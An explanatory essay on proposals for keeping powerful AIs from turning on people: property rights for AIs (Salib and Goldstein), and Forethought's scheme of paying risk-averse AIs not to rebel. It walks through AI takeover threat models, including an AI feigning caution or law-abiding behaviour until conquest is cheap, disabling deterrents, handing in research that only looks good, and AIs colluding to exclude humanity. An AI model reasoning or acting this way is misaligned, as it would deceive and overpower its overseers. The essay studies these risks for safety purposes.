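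An AI with property could also spend it on weapons, political influence or making itself smarter. In the worst case, people might have won an early war, but contracts would delay it until they were certain to lose. Salib and Goldstein would reduce this danger by making the rights conditional. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose its money or its right to trade. But people would have to detect the violation and be strong enough to impose the penalty.

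### Paying an AI not to rebel

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants to make AIs less willing to gamble. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he said that people in rich democracies have a lot to lose, which is largely why rebellions are much rarer there than they used to be elsewhere. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would be hard to satisfy this way. If it had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion, people would have to offer it $500 trillion not to try.

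An AI with sharply diminishing returns would be far cheaper. In Forethought's main example, the value an AI places on having x dollars is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

which starts at zero and never exceeds 1, however rich the AI becomes. Owning the universe is worth about 1 to it, so an even chance of owning the universe is worth 0.5. Suppose it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of $394 is then worth just over 0.5, and the AI accepts. Spread out as a wage, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI with a ten-thousandth of this aversion to risk would want about $3.94 million, which might still be a bargain for the work of a superintelligence.

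Paying an AI not to fight people can work even if it does not care about them, but it must think they are more likely to pay than it is to win. If it is 99% sure of winning, it will refuse any sum unless it is more than 99% sure of being paid.

That makes it essential that the AI trusts people to keep their promises. MacAskill told Wiblin that an AI today cannot sue anyone who breaks a promise to it, and cannot easily tell a real offer from a test, because people control everything it sees. Forethought proposes actually paying AIs, starting with small sums, and building a public record that would be hard to fake. A charity with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests could make the promises more credible. An outsider would find it hard to recruit the AI with a larger bribe if it cares mainly about how likely it is to be paid.

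Developers would also have to make AIs cautious, and they can train them only on small gambles. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models that learned caution at low stakes kept much but not all of it when the stakes were astronomically high, though those gambles were hypothetical. An AI that already wanted to take over could also pretend to be cautious until it had a real opportunity.

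### Would AIs find compromise cheaper than conquest?

If AIs gain power gradually, they may have better options than war for a long time. AIs that were better than people at most jobs could become rich by selling their work, and would gain little by attacking people who posed no threat. They would also need rules to protect them from one another, and an AI that helped confiscate people's property would weaken the rules that protected its own. Younger people do not confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because they would worry about being next. AIs might have the same worry, since newer models would eventually make them obsolete too.

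War also destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. As the AI gets stronger, the smallest share it will accept rises. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting, so people could keep at most about 2% in a peaceful split.

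But 2% could be enough. If Christiano is right that sparing people would take no more than a billionth of the resources a powerful AI would eventually control, then even a one in a million chance of losing everything in a war would be a good reason to leave them alone. On this reasoning, people could deter an AI much stronger than they are.

However, the AI must also expect peace to be safer than war. People left in peace might build a rival or find a way to switch the AI off, and if the AI thought that was more likely than losing a war, it would have reason to attack. It could also take away people's chips and weapons without killing them, and they could then no longer deter it. A patient AI could obey the law for years, growing richer and more trusted, until it would lose almost nothing by going to war. A gradual transition gives both people and AIs time to prepare.

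AIs could also respect one another's property but not ours. In the 1880s European governments negotiated with one another over African territory while largely ignoring the claims of the people who lived there. Several AIs that could jointly defeat humanity might likewise prefer to share the Earth only among themselves.

Even if AIs did obey the law, property rights alone would not feed people who had nothing left to sell. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels, people starve because machines can outbid them for land. Shares in AI companies, or public pensions funded by taxing those companies, could give people an income that did not depend on their work. People would then rely on AIs continuing to respect claims that humans could no longer enforce.

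### When people can no longer fight back

Trade protects people only while their work is worth more than the resources they use. Payment protects them only while an AI has real doubts about winning a conflict, and human courts can bind it only while somebody can enforce their rulings.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could preserve the balance by learning skills that complement those of AIs, or by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than people. But a sufficiently powerful AI could disable that system first. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that powerful.

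A balance of power among AIs could outlast people's power. People might remain safe without being able to defend themselves if many AIs needed a reliable legal system and excluding people from it would make the other AIs nervous. But people would have no remedy if the AIs found a way to exclude them safely. Rewards from distant civilisations for sparing people would not depend on human power either, but nobody knows whether any civilisation would offer them.

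Only a motive in the AI itself would protect people without depending on somebody else's power. That motive could be care for people, or a reluctance to kill them that holds even when killing would be profitable and safe. Developers would have to build it in while they could still correct their mistakes. People could also try to prevent such an imbalance of power from arising. Yudkowsky favours an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on dangerous AIs might be wise, but they see serious political and practical barriers to one.

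Temporary protections could still give people time for that work. Forethought proposes paying moderately powerful AIs to reveal that they have the wrong goals and to do research on making later AIs safe. An indifferent AI might hand in research that only looked good, particularly if good research would help people control or replace it. Forethought would therefore hold back some of the payment until people could judge the research properly. This gives the AI a reason to do the research well only if it expects that people will still be able to pay it then.
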